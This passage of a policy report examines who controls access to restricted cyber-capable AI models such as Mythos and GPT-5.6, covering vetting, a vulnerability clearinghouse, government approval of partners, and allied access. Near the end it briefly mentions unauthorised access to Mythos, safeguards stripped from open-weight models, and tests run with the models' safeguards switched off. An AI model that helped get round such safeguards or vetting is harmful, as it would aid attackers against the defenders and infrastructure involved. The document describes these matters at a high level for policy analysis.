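OpenAI's programme depended on verifying that applicants were defenders, while Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had chosen for the importance of their software. Verification can admit many more people, including independent researchers, who find a large share of flaws, but it cannot establish what someone will do with their access. Anthropic has since moved towards verification, and individuals can now apply for Defense Access with a passport and a description of their security work.

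The companies differ more over how long they restrict a model. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in June, then released it broadly about two weeks later. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, and it still limits its newer Mythos models to vetted users.

### Briefings and access for agencies

Before launching Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed senior officials at CISA, CAISI and elsewhere in the federal government on how the model could be used for attack and defence. A company official told Defense One that involving the government early "was a priority from the start". Washington Technology reported that Anthropic held sessions for agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, mainly about defending their systems against attacks that used such models. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee had a briefing later that month.

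A briefing is much less useful than access, and CISA, the agency responsible for defending civilian federal networks, got access to Mythos Preview late. Axios reported in April that CISA was not part of the first rollout. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, published just after the June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reported that the agency had received full access about a week before publication. CISA therefore waited about two months while private companies used the model.

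The report gives no reason for the delay. An obvious possible cause is Trump's instruction that agencies stop using Anthropic's products. Another possible cause is CISA's weakened state. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) describes CISA as an agency that Trump had "hollowed out" and whose partnerships with infrastructure operators he had largely frozen. No published account shows which of the two caused the delay.

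Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to help federal bodies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Trump signed the order about a week before CISA itself had full access to Mythos Preview.

A US official told Defense One that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had not set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. Technology leaders at other agencies complained privately that ONCD had not adequately briefed them on using it to scan for flaws. These complaints are anonymous, but the missing guidance would matter. An agency that finds a serious flaw in a commercial product needs to know whether to tell the vendor at once, whether an intelligence agency may ask it to wait, and where to store the finding in the meantime. Without a common rule, two agencies that found the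 same flaw could handle it in opposite ways.

### Using a supplier the Pentagon had excluded

All of this happened while the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic stood. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, may even have used the model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Releases Guardrail-Free Mythos 5 to Security Researchers* states that Anthropic deployed Mythos models inside the agency for operational cybersecurity work. This claim deserves some caution because a trade site made it in passing, but other evidence also shows the government working closely with the company. The Commerce Department's June list of approved Mythos 5 users included federal agencies, and since October officials have helped Anthropic review applications for its top tier.

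The government's position is less contradictory than it looks. The Pentagon objected to restrictions that could stop Claude from doing what a commander asked in an operation, and an agency scanning its own code for flaws is unlikely to run into those restrictions. But the agencies' behaviour makes it harder to argue that Anthropic might sabotage its products, because officials who feared sabotage would be very unlikely to let the company's model search their most sensitive software.

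Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in April that the government needed to "make amends with Anthropic" and help it prevent Chinese theft of its models. Instead, agencies worked around the dispute and gained access one at a time.

### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the June order required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators within 30 days. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning so that teams did not duplicate work, verify reported flaws, and help distribute patches in order of importance. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

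Gold Eagle is operating, at least in a basic form. CyberScoop reported at the launch that the White House said the project was already receiving information on flaws and prioritising patches. Reports enter through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software sorts and ranks them, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then work with the vendor on a fix. Anthropic supports the project.

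A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that experts had doubts about its funding, leadership and reach. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said the CERT center lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. She also pointed out that coordinated scanning "only works on the people inside the tent", since researchers elsewhere will scan what they like and report to maintainers directly. She thought a more realistic goal for Gold Eagle was to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

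The experts were more hopeful about warnings. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a water company which of 50 patches to install first. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after working exploits, so these warnings need to come quickly.

It is unclear who is responsible for the project. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, while *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes all three as managing it. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the Treasury's role. But security researchers have worked for years with CISA and the CERT center, not with the Treasury. CISA's standing has not recovered. In October, Geller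 (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was absent from the administration's newest AI security project.

A central store of unpatched flaws would also be very attractive to thieves. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The same worry applies to Anthropic, whose ledger in November included about 30,600 findings it had not made public.

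### What voluntary participation leaves out

Neither Glasswing nor Gold Eagle can make anyone install a patch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for coordinating fixes. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the June order told it to do so where appropriate. Those directives do not bind a private hospital or power company unless a contract or another law applies them.

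Anthropic's restraint also cannot bind its competitors. In June, the company estimated that its competitors could have models of Mythos's class from December 2026. If one of them releases such a model without strong safeguards, attackers will have no reason to look for a way into Glasswing. OpenAI also chose to restrict a cyber model, but the next developer has no obligation to do the same.

Companies that share information also have little legal protection. The order's confidentiality terms cover models that developers share with officials under Section 3, but not flaws that companies report to the clearinghouse under Section 2(d). A bank may hesitate to report a security flaw in its own systems to the Treasury, which also houses the regulator of national banks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the clearinghouse's usefulness to depend on industry participation and on the rules agencies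 adopted for sharing. The president cannot protect companies by order from lawsuits over what they share, so Congress would have to provide that protection.

Partners cannot count on keeping access to the model. Anthropic's terms let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The government can also end access, as it did with Mythos 5 in June. A utility that rebuilt its security work around Mythos could suddenly lose its main tool, even if it had done nothing wrong.

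Vetting also fails sometimes. Hayden Smith, a co-founder of the security firm Hunted Labs, warned in April that even with deep vetting, the chance of Mythos reaching the wrong hands was "barely a hypothetical". Reports of unauthorised access followed, and the White House reportedly suspected a China-linked group. Some leakage is hard to avoid at this scale. If each of 200 partners had a 1% chance of losing control of a login in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one did would be about 87%. Anthropic can at least cut off a stolen login once it notices, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the model.

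### The defenders' reply

Supporters of Glasswing think it is unfair to compare it with a perfect programme. Without Glasswing, they argue, the 10,000 flaws that partners found would have remained unknown to the people able to fix them. Anthropic can also point to faster patching by some partners. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic has widened access at each step, from about 50 organisations in April to any defender who can pass its checks in October.

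They also doubt that the government would do better. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that a state-run clearinghouse invites groupthink and regulatory capture, and lets officials see more of companies' algorithms and weights. It favours the decentralised system in which researchers report flaws under widely accepted norms, and offers Glasswing as a model. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was "doing a great job". IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have started their own projects to coordinate fixes.

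This argument is persuasive about speed. Anthropic's partners were scanning code before the president signed an order, and Gold Eagle's first month gave critics little reason to think the Treasury would have moved faster. But Glasswing is an odd example of decentralisation, since one company decided who could take part and what the public would learn. Stamos still wants the government involved. He wants it to restaff CISA and rebuild the relationships the agency lost, because Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws.

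### The pause on general releases

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei said the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve.

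The pause does not end restricted access. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic still offers that model to vetted organisations through the verification programmes, and in October it promised members of every tier access to "new models moving forward". If it keeps that promise, vetted users will get each new model while everyone else waits. Restricted access, which began as an exception for one unusually dangerous model, would temporarily become the normal way for outsiders to get Anthropic's latest models.

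That makes the conditions for getting access much more important. In April, an organisation outside Glasswing could not use one model but could still use Anthropic's other new releases. During the pause, a company with no security team may fall several models behind a competitor that has one. The vetted group has also grown a lot. Anyone with a paid individual plan can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If it approves applicants freely, the pause will keep new models from ordinary customers but not from a patient attacker with a convincing false identity. If it approves few applicants, small hospitals and utilities will have to rely on the security firms that build Mythos into their products.

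Anthropic set the condition for ending the pause and will judge for itself when its filters are good enough. It could ask CAISI to check them, but the public would not see CAISI's report while the halt on publication lasts.

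## Who decides which organisations and allied governments get access

Anthropic chose the first Project Glasswing partners itself in April 2026, but by October it was reviewing applications for its top tier of access together with the US government. Supporters of the change think officials are better judges of threats, while critics think the developer knows its model and customers best. Allied governments have a separate complaint because American officials can now influence when British or German defenders get a model, but do not answer to voters in either country.

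### What developers and officials each know

A developer can see how customers use its model, cut off a suspicious account and decide on applications quickly. But it also has commercial reasons to prefer some applicants to others. Amazon, for example, is both a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic.

Officials know more about threats than AI companies do. An intelligence agency may have learned that hackers are inside an applicant's network, or that a foreign state influences the applicant, but be unable to share the evidence with a company. The White House made a similar claim about the foreign telecommunications company that had access to Mythos. Officials also deal with every developer, so they can stop an applicant that Anthropic has rejected from trying OpenAI.

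Officials also answer to voters in principle, but voters cannot judge the government's choice of partners because it has refused to name the ones it cleared.

### The objection to widening Glasswing

In late April Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, in addition to the first 50 or so. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that David Sacks shared the doubts about computing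 power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The fear of misuse had some recent support. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, a small group of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission. If each partner had a 1% yearly risk of a stolen login, going from 50 partners to 120 would raise the chance of at least one stolen login in a year from about 40% to 70%. However, the forum users got in when the programme was at its smallest, so keeping it small was not enough to keep it secure.

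The worry about computing power is a weaker reason for officials to limit access. Both The Next Web and The Decoder list the NSA among the organisations using Mythos, which supports earlier trade press claims that the agency had the model. An official who decides whether a power company may have a security tool should not also be competing with that company to use it. A large customer that needs guaranteed capacity can reasonably ask its supplier to include it in a contract.

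About five weeks later, Anthropic gave access to roughly 150 more organisations, over twice the number the White House had objected to. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government and others for several weeks before the expansion. Neither side has explained what changed officials' minds. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that the company declined to name the additions.

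### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In April, OpenAI put federal applicants to its programme for cyber defenders through the same checks as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Two months later, government officials were checking OpenAI's customers.

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part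 of the government had tested and approved it.

The GPT‑5.6 preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Decoder reported that Altman told staff in an internal memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Under that arrangement, no company would get access until officials agreed, whereas sharing the list would only let them object to a name.

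The government's records fit the memo better. The earliest of the 28 withheld messages that name cleared partners is dated 25 June, the day before the preview. That message may have been about Mythos 5 instead, because Lutnick approved a list of users for that model on 26 June.

OpenAI's test results gave officials some reason for caution. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, using about a third as much output. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and exploit primitives without building a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others.

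CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed reports that the government had given a "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). That is legally correct, but OpenAI had delayed a launch at the government's request and went ahead after government testing, which is why the Center for American Progress sees the episode as formalising government approval of releases.

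### Approval of partner lists

On 17 July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for its cyber model. Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would handle the approvals, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Covering the same report, Quartz (2026) wrote more cautiously that the administration was "moving to" take control.

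There is little evidence for Gold Eagle's reported role in deciding which partners get access, since CNBC relied on a single source and the June order gives the clearinghouse no say over partners. But the withheld messages show that some part of the government was approving partners from June to September. The official's denial does not contradict this, because approving a customer is different from approving a release.

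Anthropic's October terms mention government review only for the top tier, which is for teams that test attacks on critical systems, so the arrangement seems narrower than CNBC described. This division is sensible because officials can add most where an applicant's mistakes could do the most harm, and they would struggle to vet thousands of ordinary security teams within days.

### The criteria

The June order gave no criteria for choosing partners, and officials have published none since. OpenAI did not name its preview partners or say what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

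Applicants could infer a little from the decisions. Lutnick's list of 26 June contained American institutions, so nationality evidently mattered, and the dispute over the telecommunications company shows that links to China can disqualify an applicant. An American water company could therefore guess that it had a good chance, but a Canadian software firm with a Chinese investor could not tell whether to apply, sell the stake or give up.

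This uncertainty bothers people who otherwise accept regulation. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supports clear rules but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In the same article, Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that developers could game published benchmarks. That is a problem for tests that decide which models to restrict, but it matters less for choosing partners, because a company cannot easily fake qualifications such as running a water system.

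### The commercial value of going first

Early access helps a company compete as well as defend itself. OpenAI said that Sol set a new record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, so its preview partners had a better programming tool than their rivals. A thirteen-day lead is a modest advantage, but it could recur with every major release. Mythos users have had their advantage for longer, although Anthropic gave them the model only for security work.

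Whoever decides which companies get access gains influence over those that want it. A business might avoid criticising an administration that could leave it off a list. No public evidence shows that officials have used the lists this way, but the worry is reasonable after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which one court found retaliation and another did not. A developer could abuse the same power by favouring its investors or large customers.

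Limiting how preview partners use a model would reduce the problem, whoever chooses the partners. If they could use it only to find and fix flaws until its general release, they would gain little over their competitors, and the government would have less to offer as a favour.

### Foreign partners and the return of Mythos 5

The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a person familiar with the matter, who told the Financial Times that the countries included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. Ten days after they joined, the export control order barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to any foreigner without a licence.

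American institutions on Lutnick's list could use the model again from 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait even after the controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for them and the remaining domestic partners, and gave no date.

The same thing happened in September with the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic at first offered it only to "a set of U.S. organizations", although no public export control order required this restriction. The company said it was working with the government to add others, including foreign organisations, as quickly as possible.

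The order of 12 June alarmed allied governments. Leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed whether their countries needed "tech sovereignty" to avoid relying on American companies, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). The order also undercut the administration's export programme, which bundles American infrastructure, tools and models for allies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A government is less likely to buy such a package after seeing Washington switch off a similar product.

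Access for individual European companies also leaves out small hospitals and utilities that would never qualify as partners. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, works with all 27 member states and could warn these organisations about flaws if it had a restricted model. It would then hold details of many unpatched flaws, so it would need security at least as strict as a company's.

### The request about Britain's testers

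On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received a model. The official justified the request on the grounds that the developers are "American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

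Anthropic appeared to comply with the request and did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic would not discuss the matter with Politico, nor would OpenAI with Bloomberg, which also got no answer from the White House. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The request may therefore be older than Politico's report, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons for not submitting the first model.

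The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to check. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June, so British testers had early access then. The claim could still be true if American testers had always gone first.

The security reason is also stronger for some recipients than for others. Giving American defenders a head start makes sense when the alternative is giving hundreds of companies a hacking model at once. But AISI is a single government body that tests models for danger, and it had already handled earlier ones. It also has about eight times CAISI's budget. In July the two had jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Keeping AISI waiting meant a developer might launch a model before the better-funded tester had checked it for faults.

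On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI models before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was by then preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

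### Whether allied defenders need assured access

The fullest case for allied access is *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that the June order proved a foreign government can withdraw them within days. Most allies cannot build their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. Britain has put £2 billion into public computing, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much.

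They worry most that attackers will have strong models whatever the US government does. Criminals can abuse ordinary accounts or strip the safeguards from open-weight models. An ally could then be attacked with models nearly as good as the best, without having the best ones to defend itself.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how far this had gone by July.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
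|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target, out of 41 exploit tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what a partner with reduced safeguards could do, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. On these results, a thief who stole a Mythos login would have gained abilities that no free model offered, which supports the American concern about leaks. But Kimi K3 completed one whole attack, and defenders without a frontier model already had to prepare for attackers with a model nearly as good. As open models improve, a leak helps attackers less and exclusion harms allies more, so the case for keeping allies waiting should weaken.

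Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An ally can fix these without Mythos, so a few weeks' delay would often do little harm. Allied defenders benefit, too, when American partners fix flaws in software that everyone uses. They lose most from a delay when the software is their own. If a German company makes the controllers in many European factories, American partners scanning their own code are unlikely to find the controllers' flaws.

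The risk of leaks also depends on the recipient. A foreign telecommunications company with thousands of staff and questionable owners is a much greater risk than a national cyber agency with a few cleared users. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that developers keep access open for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when governments restrict everyone else. That seems right for the agencies, but a security product built on the model could often be enough for infrastructure operators.

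Another objection is that June may have been a one-off. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. The September request, made a month after their paper, partly supports their view because officials again put Americans first, though they asked rather than ordered. The quick reversal is some evidence against it, because it suggests that an ally's objections count.

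### What criteria, appeals and treaties would settle

If the criteria were published, applicants could judge whether to apply and what to change first. Officials could publish them without naming any partner, for example by listing the industries that qualify, the security they expect and the kinds of foreign ownership that would disqualify an applicant. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. Someone would still have to decide whether the company or the government applies them, but that choice would matter less if both had to use the same criteria.

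An appeal would help only if it were fast. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days, so a company that waited a month for a ruling would win access to a model already on general sale. A reviewer with security clearance could decide within a few days whether the evidence supported a refusal, without showing the evidence to the applicant. Developers would also need the right to appeal, since officials can block a customer that a developer wants to serve.

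Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate standing assurances like those that governments use for energy and defence supplies. These would include published grounds for restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies when access ends. Washington has already treated some allies better than others in the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports, which gave 18 close allies preferential treatment and capped most other countries' imports of computing power. This annoyed the allies subject to the cap. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, so allies have reason to want something more durable than a regulation.

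A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it could not guarantee access. The United States could withdraw from it, and a developer could still refuse to sell. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it did not fully trust the United States to keep GPS available in a crisis. Negotiators would also have to decide what an ally may do with the software flaws it finds using a model. American companies would object if a foreign spy agency used their model to find flaws in American software and kept them secret, so a treaty would probably have to require allies to report such flaws to the software's maker.

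Access for testing would be easier to agree on than general access. CAISI and AISI could agree in writing to receive each new model on the same day and compare their findings. American testers would lose their early access, but developers would no longer have to infer from the latest request whether they may share a model with AISI.
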